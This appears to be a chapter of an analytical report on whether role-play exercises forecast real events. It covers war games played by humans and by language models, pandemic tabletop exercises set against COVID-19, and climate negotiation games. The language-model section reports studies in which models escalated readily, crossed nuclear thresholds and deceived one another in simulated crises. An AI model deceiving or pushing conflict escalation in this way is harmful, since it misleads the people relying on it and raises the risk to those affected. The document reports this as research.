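Experts who do play may not believe the result. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up the rest of its electricity generator. To find out how the new market would behave, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, played the managers of the competing generators in a series of trading simulations. According to Green, who interviewed one of Contact's managers, the executives ignored the exercise because they behaved so differently in these roles from how they thought companies would and should behave. The manager said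 afterwards that the role play had "already foretold the future". This is one man's recollection after the event, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. But the executives evidently produced a different forecast by playing the roles than they had as experts, even though their knowledge was the same.

Experiments show that simply assigning people a role can bias their judgments. Babcock and colleagues (1995) told participants that they would represent either the complainant or the defendant in a legal dispute. Everyone then read the same material and estimated a fair judgment. The two groups' estimates differed because each interpreted the facts in its own side's favor. In an older experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961), participants called "cost analysts" and participants called "sales analysts" made different forecasts from the same numbers. Statman and Tyebjee repeated the study in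 1985, with consistent results.

These findings show that assigned roles distort judgement, but the distortion is not purely a fault in role play.

Real parties to a dispute also interpret the facts in their own favour, and a forecaster wants players who make the same mistakes. The Panalba role play was accurate only because the role-playing boards made a choice that hardly anyone favoured when Armstrong asked for personal views.

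The distortion does cause trouble when organisers ask players for an impartial opinion. Someone who has just spent an hour defending the hospital's management is a poor judge of which settlement would be fair, and possibly of how likely each settlement is. It is therefore safer to treat the group's decision as the forecast and to collect probabilities from people who didn't play.

### Language models as players

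Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also play the roles. They cost far less than a group of officials and can play a scenario hundreds of times. To be useful for forecasting, they would have to change their behaviour with the role as people do.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same war game to people and to language models. They recruited 214 participants with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which an American carrier group met many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

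The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers then told every team, whatever it had recommended, that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams chose again. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total. No one played China, so the game was more like a scripted tabletop exercise than the conflicts in which Green's players faced each other.

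For the comparison, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 such games for each set-up and used three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by people (of 21) | Chance of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one |
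|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With only 48 human teams, a fairly large difference could go unnoticed, so the true agreement may be lower. Counting all actions equally also hides differences on the actions that matter most in a crisis. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on the most actions but was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at the Chinese vessels. When the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, it fired more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

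In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and in the second they were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more, though only for automated targeting. The models' choices therefore differed from the experts' in more than aggressiveness. They also varied from one model to the next, so a forecaster who changed models might get a different forecast.

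The models imitated people's discussions less well than their decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to discuss the matter until they agreed. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions still made all three models more aggressive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved closer to the human teams, while GPT-4o became more aggressive than them. Longer discussions also made every model choose more actions than people did.

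When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then every member as an aggressive sociopath, no model's actions changed significantly. This is the most worrying result for casting, because an exercise that depends on differences between the parties needs players who respond to those differences. However, the descriptions concerned the players' personalities and not the office they held, so the test isn't the same as casting someone as a nurse or a manager.

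Developers have since replaced these three models, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to produce better discussions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and had them play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, so each model had an adversary to react to. According to a summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the simulations ran to more than 300 turns, and the models deceived one another and reasoned about what the other side believed.

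This play is much more sophisticated than the polite discussions of 2024, but it isn't obviously more like human play. All three models readily crossed nuclear thresholds, although strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

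Real leaders sometimes back down, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. A player that never concedes can't forecast a conflict that ends in a concession. It would have been wrong about one of Green's cases, in which the Dutch government gave protesting artists what they wanted. The same models might well compromise over a museum or a pay claim, since their refusal to concede may be specific to nuclear crises or to the way Payne set up the game. Payne considers AI simulation useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

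Earlier work had found that language models tend to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which five models each controlled eight imaginary countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. The models initially escalated in every scenario, including one that began neutrally, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Lamparth and colleagues mention a similar result from early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

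Organisers may also have to choose which language the models play in. Payne ran all his simulations in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether other languages carry cultural associations that make a model more restrained. If they do, a simulated Japanese prime minister might decide differently in Japanese than in English. Organisers would then need to extend Armstrong's precaution of writing two independent descriptions of a conflict to translations.

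### Scoring models against real decisions

Agreement with human players doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that matched them perfectly would also repeat their errors. Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with experts in an invented crisis, so neither could be checked against a real decision. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has a similar limitation because it compares models with groups of students in four classroom simulations. Each group represents a country or organisation and picks one economic, one security and one political action per round.

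*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) comes closer to real events. It has eight models play a game about sovereignty over Greenland and compares their actions with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison can show whether models use force more often than governments have, but not whether they would use it in the right cases. If governments threatened force in three disputes out of ten, a model that also did so in three out of ten would look realistic even if it had picked three different disputes.

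Researchers could instead have models replay a historical conflict and compare the ending with what happened. Hua and colleagues did something like this in WarAgent, which simulates the First and Second World Wars with language models as the agents, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). But the models have read about both wars, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably make it behave as if it didn't know. Disguising the names, as Green did for his human players, may not solve this either. He put his conflict descriptions online more than twenty years ago and published the outcomes, so a model may have learned both.

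*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* avoids the problem by using a conflict that began after the models' training data ended, and by giving them only the information available at each moment. But the models reason about the crisis as observers instead of playing the parties to it. A comparable test of role play would put models on opposing sides of an unresolved dispute, record the decision they reach, and compare it with the real decision once that is made. Repeating this over enough disputes would give a hit rate to compare with the 62% that Green's human groups achieved.

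## What the script decides: pandemic exercises compared with COVID-19

Green's role players could settle a dispute however they liked. Officials in a pandemic tabletop exercise have much less freedom, because the designers decide beforehand how fast the disease spreads and how many people it kills. Journalists later credited several of these exercises with foreseeing COVID-19, but many of the similarities they listed had been written into the script. Those similarities are not evidence that acting out a pandemic improves a forecast.

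### How the designers built Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held the Clade X pandemic exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018), the players were eight former senior US officials and a serving member of Congress. They spent the day playing members of the president's National Security Council, while the Center's staff acted as experts and facilitators, in front of 150 spectators.

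The designers needed a disease first. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X model* (2018) divides the population into eight groups: susceptible (S), infected but not yet ill (E), severely ill (I_S), mildly ill (I_M), in hospital (H), convalescing (C), recovered (R) and dead (D). Equations then move people from one group to the next. The first gives the rate at which susceptible people become infected:

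dS/dt = −βS(I_S + ε_M·I_M + ε_H·H) ÷ N

N is the population and β sets how fast the disease spreads. The two ε terms adjust how much the mildly ill and the hospital patients add to the spread. No term in the equation represents the players' decisions.

The designers also chose how contagious and deadly the disease was. Each patient infected two or three others, half of those infected became severely ill, and about 20% of the severely ill died even with good care. About 10% of those infected therefore died (0.5 × 0.2).

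The organisers presented the resulting case curve in briefings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018) show just over 5,000 cases worldwide on 1 June, 34,172 on 17 June and about 8.7 million on 15 September. The total therefore doubled roughly every six days at first and every 11 days over the summer.

The players received the rest of the story through injects. In the first meeting, they learned that Australia, China and Singapore had stopped all travel from Germany and Venezuela, where the outbreak began. They also heard that 65% of the American public wanted to suspend such travel and that US trade with Germany was worth $170 billion a year. The organizers then used a slide to ask them whether the president should suspend flights from both countries.

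None of the guests played the president. The second meeting opened with the news that he had suspended travel for four weeks and decided against sending medical aid to Venezuela. The published slides contain only this course of events, so it is unclear whether different advice would have changed it.

The players did not control the death toll either. In June the staff briefed them that 0.5 to 2 million Americans might die over the next year. The exercise ended with 15 million American deaths and 150 million worldwide. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* attributes this to the failure to develop a vaccine within 20 months. The designers had fixed the vaccine's timing, much as designers of AI exercises often fix the date of a technical advance. One of their slides plotted deaths against the timing of the vaccine, so with an earlier date the same discussion would have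 ended in a much milder pandemic.

Some of the press nevertheless treated the model's output as a warning about the real world. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists several news headlines about 900 million deaths, six times the toll at the end of the exercise.

Some of the content did come from the players. HeraldNet reports that when they discussed who should lead the response, one argued for a person who ranked above the agencies and whom the president would listen to. Congresswoman Susan Brooks complained that one advocacy group after another came to her to demand priority for vaccines.

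Clade X's six official recommendations, which included making vaccines within months and building a stronger public health system, are easy to confuse with the players' unscripted discussions. The recommendations were already in the slides, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presented them at the end of the exercise day. The Center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) promised that a separate summary of the discussions would come in the following weeks. The recommendations may be good, but they are the organisers' views and not findings from the play.

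### Four more exercises

Dark Winter, held in June 2001, used much the same format. Former officials played a National Security Council responding to a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, as himself. The final script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), leaves out everything the players said and decided, but it includes overcrowded hospitals, closed foreign borders, false cures on the internet and a Texas governor who blocks travel from Oklahoma.

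The players' main decision was how to use 12 million doses of vaccine. The three options would have left 8.9 million, 6.1 million or 1.4 million doses in reserve. At the start of the second meeting, set six days later, only 1.25 million remained, fewer than any option would have left. The designers explained that rising cases had created political pressure to vaccinate more widely. It therefore seems that the players would have faced a shortage whichever option they chose.

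In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency planning responded to a simulated influenza pandemic, many of them in their own jobs. The script began in the seventh week of the pandemic and assumed that up to half the population would be infected, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Public Health England concluded in its report that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. Organisations' plans did not fit together, and participants doubted that social care could support the patients whom hospitals would have to discharge.

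The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the script, a bird flu virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge, trouble requesting supplies and too little domestic capacity to make protective equipment.

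Event 201 followed that October. Government officials, business leaders and academics discussed a fictional coronavirus that had passed from livestock to farmers in Brazil. Rivers (2019) described her model of the outbreak in *Event 201 Model*, dated 11 October, a week before the players met. She gave the virus a death rate of 7% and a reproduction number of 1.7, meaning that each patient infected 1.7 others on average in a population without immunity. Her model placed one to four imported cases in each of 300 large cities and simulated each city's outbreak separately.

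The table lists separately the figures the designers set and three problems often cited as successful predictions. It shows whether the designers or the players supplied each problem. A dash means the problem was not a prominent result of the exercise.

| Event | Pathogen (scripted) | Deaths (scripted) | Period covered (scripted) | Shortages | Confused authority | Travel bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
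| Dark Winter, 2001 | Smallpox | 1,000 so far; 1 million projected | 13 days | Scripted | Scripted, then debated | Scripted |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Influenza | 200,000–400,000 in the UK | From week seven | Found by participants | Found by participants | – |
| Clade X, 2018 | Engineered parainfluenza | 150 million | Five months, then an epilogue | Scripted | Scripted, then debated | Scripted abroad; debated for the US |
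| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Influenza | 586,000 in the US | Early US response | Found by participants | Found by participants | – |
| Event 201, 2019 | Coronavirus | 65 million | 18 months | Scripted, then debated | – | Scripted, then debated |
| **COVID-19** | Coronavirus | About 7 million reported; about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021 | Over three years | Occurred | Occurred | Occurred |

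### Who supplied the successful predictions

The journalist Stern, in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, credits the exercises with predicting overwhelmed hospitals, ineffective travel bans and poor coordination between levels of government. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020) also lists equipment shortages, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines.

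In Dark Winter and Clade X, the designers wrote nearly all of this into the briefings. Clade X even included school closures, a rush for surgical masks, people blaming minorities for the disease, and American states considering whether to cancel in-person voting. The designers knew the history of epidemics and did good work, but they could have published it as an essay, because the officials who later took part added nothing to its accuracy.

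The better evidence for the value of role-play comes from Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, whose participants found problems by trying to use real plans. The strongest example is the doubt about social care, because participants identified both the part of the system that might fail and the reason. In spring 2020, English hospitals did discharge thousands of patients into care homes that struggled to protect their residents.

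Even these findings are hard to score, as lists of weak points usually are. A sensible baseline would be the expectations of people who had studied only the 2003 SARS outbreak. They would probably also have expected full hospitals, scarce masks and arguments over travel, though perhaps not the trouble with social care.

Organisers rarely collect the data needed to compare an exercise's results with a later epidemic. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises they held with American health departments between 2003 and 2006. They used participants' self-evaluations, after-action reports and evaluation forms. These sources can show whether an exercise was useful to participants, but not whether its results resembled what happened later.

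Event 201's choice of a coronavirus is the most famous match with COVID-19, but it is one of the least informative. Only one of the five exercises in the table used a coronavirus, and Scientific American reports dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades. With that many attempts, at least one was likely to use the right family of virus. Morhard, one of the organisers, told the magazine that the world was seeing up to 200 epidemic events a year and that one would eventually cause a pandemic, which is a reasonable argument for preparing but not a forecast of a coronavirus in 2019.

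Early estimates had each COVID-19 patient infecting two or three others, more than in Event 201, but fewer than 1% of infected people died, compared with 7% in the exercise. Rivers's description now includes a disclaimer that the model cannot be applied to the real outbreak because its inputs differ.

### What the exercises missed

Stern lists more misses than successes. The exercises underestimated how quickly scientists would develop vaccines, how much mask policies would matter and how political the reaction to both would become. They did not include a virus that kept evolving or a crisis that lasted for years. Scientific American adds two misses, the shortage of diagnostic tests and leaders who rejected the advice of public health specialists.

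Several of these misses came directly from the scripts. The Clade X designers expected a vaccine to take more than 12 months, and Event 201's designers ruled one out for the first year. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Clade X also gave its players a working test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) within four weeks of the first illness, so they could not have discovered the problem that arose in February 2020, when the CDC's real test kits were faulty.

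The designers also assumed people would want the vaccine. In Dark Winter, crowds riot outside a vaccination site in Philadelphia and a mother pleads for a dose for her child. The last meeting of Clade X is about whether health workers, the elderly or the winners of a lottery should be vaccinated first. Rich countries did face that question in early 2021, but within months many of them had more doses than people willing to take them.

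Most of the scenarios did not cover variants or the full length of the pandemic. Dark Winter covered 13 days. Event 201 stopped after 18 months, although its organisers expected the pandemic to continue until there was a vaccine or until 80–90% of the world's population had been exposed. Rivers assumed that the outbreak would run uninterrupted, although she noted that people in real outbreaks change their behaviour, which usually slows the growth. COVID-19 came in waves as people stayed at home, went out again and were exposed to new variants.

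Most pandemic exercises were known to deal with early containment and neglect the later phases. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia*, a 2010 study of six countries, reported this criticism in all six.

The political misses are more relevant to role play, because players ought to be able to produce political behaviour. But nobody played the people who caused the trouble in 2020. Clade X had no opponents of restrictions and nobody playing the president, so the organisers decided what the president did. Most of its players were former officials who had spent their careers working with expert advice. Green and Armstrong would have cast the quarrelling parties separately and let them meet. None of these five exercises tried that, but a group playing a president in an election year, his health advisers and hostile governors might have produced something closer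 to what happened in 2020.

Experts who assessed preparedness without role play also did not foresee the American failure. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness, as Scientific American notes, but it became one of the countries hit hardest by COVID-19.

Designers have since added problems that earlier exercises missed. Stern describes a 2022 exercise in Brussels where current and former ministers faced misinformation and resistance to public health measures. Toner, who had led Clade X, told Stern that some participants kept returning to what they had done during COVID. Adding problems seen during COVID-19 makes the scenarios more realistic about that pandemic, but not necessarily about the next one.

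### How one number changed Dark Winter's lesson

The choice of a disease's features can also determine what players learn. *CIDRAP News*, the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, summed up Dark Winter in its headline, *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Whether the shortage would cripple the response depended mostly on how many people each patient infected.

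The Dark Winter designers projected 3,000 cases in the first generation of the disease, 30,000 in the second, 300,000 in the third and 3 million in the fourth, with a million deaths. Cases grew tenfold about every 17 days in these projections, which the designers called "highly speculative". They told the players that one case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, that few people were still immune, and that city life and travel would help the virus spread.

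Other estimates are mostly lower than Dark Winter's factor of ten. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a modelling study, treats two to five new cases per patient as plausible for historical smallpox. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites a range from 4.52 to 10.1 and uses 6.87.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security itself later assumed much lower transmission rates. In a smallpox exercise in January 2005, whose date matches its Atlantic Storm exercise, each patient in the first generation infected three people and each patient in the second infected 0.25. If Dark Winter had applied those rates to its 3,000 initial cases, with 0.25 continuing after the second generation, the first four generations would have had 3,000, 9,000, 2,250 and about 560 cases. The total would have been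 about 15,000, compared with more than 3 million in the original projection.

Fewer cases would also have changed the lesson of the exercise. By the last meeting of Dark Winter, the country had 16,000 cases, and the briefers assumed 100 contacts for each. They told the players that tracing 1.6 million people was "effectively impossible". That left mass vaccination, and 12 million doses were far too few for it. A peak of 9,000 cases would have meant 900,000 contacts, still a huge number to find within a few days, but the stockpile would have held more than ten doses for each of them. The players would probably have left worrying about a shortage of contact tracers instead of vaccine.

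The designers had some reason to assume fast spread. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission* notes that nobody knows how fast smallpox would spread in a developed country today, partly because many modern buildings recirculate their air. Spread is also likely to be fastest before doctors recognise the disease, so *Transmission patterns of smallpox* measures the first generation separately. A factor of ten is therefore defensible for an undetected first wave, but much harder to defend for four generations in a row, after the government has closed schools, isolated patients and warned the public.

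Modellers with the same evidence can still reach very different results. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* describes a meeting in April 2002 where modellers discussed their assumptions with smallpox specialists. The modellers had different interpretations of the same published statement about when patients become infectious, and this contributed to some of the most striking differences between their models.

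Designers have to choose how many people each patient infects on average. *Appendix I* (2001), a supplement to another smallpox model, explains that the researcher has to set this number before running the model. Designers could, however, run the same exercise with several groups and give half of them a slower-spreading disease. If both halves ran out of vaccine, the shortage would be a fairly robust finding, but if only one did, the organisers would know that the shortage depended on their assumption. CSIS's *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise* describes a second run of Clade X, but it used the same basic scenario, and Brooks played in both runs.

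### Whether anyone repaired the weaknesses

An exercise can be valuable without predicting anything if it leads someone to fix a problem. A successful fix can make a prediction look wrong, as when Britain reworked its plans after Grierson's war game.

Britain has a poor record of fixing the problems that its pandemic exercises reveal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had focused on influenza and on coping with its victims, and too little on stopping a disease from spreading. The inquiry also found that governments had not learned enough from their exercises. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had still not finished acting on most of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away.

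Cygnus's participants were right about social care, but the government did not act in time. Even acting on every lesson from the exercise would not have given Britain a system for mass testing and contact tracing, because the script began in week seven of an influenza pandemic, when containment was no longer an option. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, raises the possibility that exercises about influenza did some harm by shaping what decision makers expected.

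American officials had similar difficulties. McCown, who ran a series of influenza games, told Michigan Public (2020) that other national security issues had "crowded attention" in the years after the September 2001 attacks. Crimson Contagion ended a few months before COVID-19 appeared, so there was little time to replace equipment or settle who was in charge. The week before Clade X, the White House official responsible for pandemics left, and the administration disbanded his team. HeraldNet reports that audience members noticed the timing.

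Dark Winter may have done better. Within about 18 months of the exercise, the US government had arranged to buy enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. The exercise probably helped make the case, but the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 would have been a strong reason on their own. The success is also awkward, since the vaccine shortage had seemed so urgent partly because of the script's tenfold spread.

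Nuzzo, a pandemic specialist who had worked on Clade X, told Stern that many failures during COVID-19 arose because the country had not practised enough of the capacities it supposedly had. An official in a tabletop exercise can say that the stockpile will send ventilators, whereas in a functional exercise somebody has to load them onto a truck and will find out if they don't work. This is a good reason to prefer functional exercises for checking that problems have been fixed, although they cost more and still depend on the designers choosing the right things to practise.

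The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The British government ran one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It gave officials a chance to check whether the faults exposed by Cygnus remained. For example, if participants again doubted that social care could take patients discharged from hospital, that problem had not been fixed in the nine years between the exercises.

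## Computer models inside the game: climate exercises

In climate exercises, the players choose how much their countries will emit, and a computer model calculates the effect on the climate. The model serves as a rigid umpire, which makes it easier to see which part of the result comes from physics and which from people. The disease model in Clade X, by contrast, had no term for the players' decisions.

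### World Climate, round by round

World Climate is a mock UN negotiation that anyone can run with free materials from Climate Interactive, an American non-profit. More than 30,000 people have played it, from middle-school students to UN officials, according to the *Facilitator's Guide* (Jones, Johnston and colleagues, 2018).

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard session, which takes one and a half to three hours. Players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation reads a two-page briefing. A facilitator playing the UN Secretary-General then asks the delegations to agree on a plan that keeps warming by 2100 well below 2 °C.

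The delegations bargain face to face, and each announces a pledge that gives the year its emissions will stop growing, the year they will start to fall, and how fast they will fall after that. Each delegation also sets its effort on forests on a scale from 0 to 100% and states how much it will pay into the UN's Green Climate Fund or wants to receive from it.

The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs on a laptop in about a second. Its equations track carbon and heat as they move between the air, the land and the ocean. For carbon dioxide, the central relation is a running total:

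yearly change in atmospheric CO₂ = emissions − net removal by land and ocean

Emissions are currently about twice as large as removals. If the world emits two units a year and nature removes one, the air gains one. Cutting emissions by a quarter still leaves a gain of half a unit, so the concentration keeps rising, but more slowly. Many players expect it to fall as soon as emissions do, and the graph surprises them. In Rooney-Varga and colleagues' experience, the first round of pledges always misses the 2 °C goal. The delegations then negotiate a second round, and a third if time allows.

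C-ROADS uses physics to calculate temperature from the pledges, and it would calculate the same temperature if one person entered the same pledges alone. Scientists can check the model without any players by comparing its results with past measurements and with larger climate models. Role play could improve only the forecast of the pledges themselves, because those are the part that people decide.

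The exercise itself influences even the pledges that players make. In the briefing for the India team, Climate Interactive (2025) warns players that developed countries will press them to cut emissions, and points out that Americans emit seven times as much per person as Indians. An India team that argues for leniency on those grounds is partly repeating its briefing. The facilitator also supplies the 2 °C goal, and C-ROADS shows players the climate benefits of a cut but not what it would cost their economies. Both probably lead players to pledge larger cuts in later rounds than real governments would.

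Rooney-Varga and colleagues make one claim that resembles a forecast. They write that first-round pledges are often similar in kind to those that governments made for the 2015 Paris Agreement, with warming of about 3.3 °C by 2100. They give no scores for this claim, and it is weak evidence. Governments had published most of their Paris pledges by the autumn of 2015, so most of the players in the study could have known them. Many different sets of pledges also lead to the same temperature, so the total could match Paris even if the China team promised too much and the American team too little.

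### What the evaluations measured

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players before and after 39 sessions in eight countries, held between September 2015 and October 2017. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% had never played before and returned two surveys complete enough to compare.

They reported the gains as effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). The players' sense of urgency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.13, for an effect size of 0.38. The effect was 0.35 for knowledge of the impacts of climate change, 0.27 for knowing that humans cause it, 0.28 for intention to act and 0.20 for hope. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. The share of players who understood the running total rose from about a third to half, an effect of 0.35. American players who opposed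 government regulation of markets gained at least as much as the others.

Everyone in the study played the game, so there is no comparison group. This matters most for the large gain in urgency (0.86) among the third of players who started with the least. Urgency fell slightly among the third who started with the most. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling, since people near the top of the scale have little room to rise. But people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next, so some of the gain would probably have appeared without the game.

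Later evaluations addressed similar questions. Rooney-Varga (2019) reported gains in knowledge, along with emotional and social learning, from a related exercise, the Climate Action Simulation. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* describes a study in which negotiating with C-ROADS improved the knowledge, attitudes and behaviour of high school and college students. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* did use a comparison group, which played a placebo game, but it tested a choose-your-own-story game and measured emotions and beliefs.

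These studies measure knowledge, concern and willingness to act, not forecasting accuracy. A player could leave a session better informed and more worried but no better at predicting what India will pledge next.

### The 2008 climate war game

In July 2008 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, brought together 45 scientists, security strategists, business people and policy specialists to role-play a climate summit set in 2015. Real negotiators met in Paris in December 2015, so the game can be compared with what happened.

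*Climate Change War Game* (Burke and Parthemore, 2009) describes the fictional 2015 that the organisers built, in which a cyclone had killed 200,000 people in Bangladesh, a hurricane had flooded Miami, and a climate treaty agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 had been in force since 2012. The players' briefing book, *Clout and Climate Change War Game* (Burke and Parthemore, 2008), called such material plausible projections, not predictions.

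The organisers told players in the main game that governments had already agreed a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because players in an earlier test game had tended to negotiate one instead of dealing with the problems of 2015. This kept the discussion on track, but it meant the game could not explore whether governments would reach an agreement, the question a forecaster in 2008 would most have wanted to answer. The real Copenhagen conference, 17 months later, failed to produce a treaty.

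Four teams represented China, India, the European Union and the United States. The teams mixed nationalities. The China team, for example, had four Chinese members, five Americans and two Europeans. Members playing a foreign country found the role difficult at first.

C-ROADS was available throughout. According to Jones (2008), who helped operate it, the American team asked how much the US and the EU would have to cut emissions by 2025 for global emissions to start falling, if China and India met their Copenhagen targets. The answer was about 50%. After the first day, the teams' pledges added up to about half of what the summit's chairman had asked for.

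The table sets the teams' decisions beside the real ones.

| | Players in 2008 | Governments in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Moved first; offered to cut emissions to 30% below 2005 levels by 2025, with a per-person clause | Offered to cut emissions per unit of economic output; total emissions could keep rising |
| China | Accepted cuts in principle but no specific terms; wanted technology and money | Set a peak in emissions around 2030 and a target for emissions per unit of output |
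| United States and EU | Accepted that they would have to share technology, but worried about paying for a rival's growth | Developed countries had to provide finance; others could volunteer |
| All teams | Made no binding commitments | Adopted a binding agreement in which the national targets were not binding |

The players were right that rich countries would be expected to pay and that nobody would accept binding cuts. They were badly wrong about India, whose carbon dioxide emissions have more than doubled since 2005. China's real pledge was also more specific than the one the team playing China was willing to make.

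C-ROADS may have contributed to the error about the form of the pledges. Using the model persuaded players that "climate intensity" targets, which limit emissions relative to economic output, were a poor way to reduce emissions, and Jones counted this as a success. But China and India both chose such targets in 2015, so learning something true about the climate had made the players less like the governments they represented.

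The correct predictions were fairly easy, because someone who assumed that the climate disputes of 2008 would continue would have made the same ones. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, partly because the treaty required no cuts from emerging economies, and diplomats in 2008 were already arguing about binding targets and who should pay. Burke and Parthemore noticed that players carried these disputes into the fictional future.

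Accounts differ on how the game ended. According to CNAS's *Clout and Climate Change* (2008), the teams reached a framework agreement and decided to submit it to other nations. Burke and Parthemore reported a year later that the players were unable to reach a joint agreement with meaningful trade-offs or binding commitments. Both accounts could describe the same vague text, but anyone scoring the game as a forecast would have to decide whether to count the outcome as an agreement or a failure.

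Apart from the test, the game was run only once in full. CSIS's *The Climate-Trade Dilemma* describes a more recent climate and trade exercise with 25 experts. Afterward, a participant suggested that the same people in the same roles would reach a different outcome if they played again. If that is true of the 2008 game, India's offer may have depended on who was playing.

### Predicting Paris without players

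The best-scored forecasts of a climate negotiation did not use role play. In *Predicting Paris* (2016), Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided the Paris talks into 13 issues and placed the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, on the legal form of emissions targets, 0 meant no binding agreement, 50 meant that each country had to have a target but did not have to meet it, 70 added compulsory reporting, and 100 meant binding national targets. They published their forecasts before the conference opened.

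One set of forecasts came from a survey in September 2015, which 38 of 104 invited experts answered. The others came from two computer models of bargaining. For the models, the researchers estimated where 16 countries and blocs stood on each issue, how much they cared about it, and how influential they were.

The first, the Exchange Model, starts with a weighted average:

expected outcome = sum of (position × influence × importance) ÷ sum of (influence × importance)

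If two equally influential countries want 0 and 100, and the second cares three times as much, the expected outcome is 75. The model then searches for trades in which each country concedes an issue it cares about less in return for support on one it cares about more. The second model, the Predictioneer's Game, treats each issue separately. Pairs of countries make proposals and counter-proposals, and either can try to coerce the other, which must then retaliate or give in.

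After the conference, the researchers coded the agreed text on the same scales and measured how far each forecast had missed.

| Forecast | Average error (points) | Issues within 10 points (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 |
| Exchange Model, trades only between related issues | 18.6 | 2 |
| Answering 50 on every issue | 18.8 | 4 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 | 1 |
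| Exchange Model, trades between any issues | 24.4 | 0 |

Sprinz and colleagues did not report the row for answering 50 every time, but it can be calculated from their coding of the agreement. Neither model clearly beat this midpoint guess, and the typical individual expert did slightly worse than it. The experts' average was closer to the agreement than the midpoint was on only six issues, and further away on another six. The midpoint guess does reflect some information, though, because the researchers designed the scales around countries' positions, and a compromise between those positions would often land near the middle.

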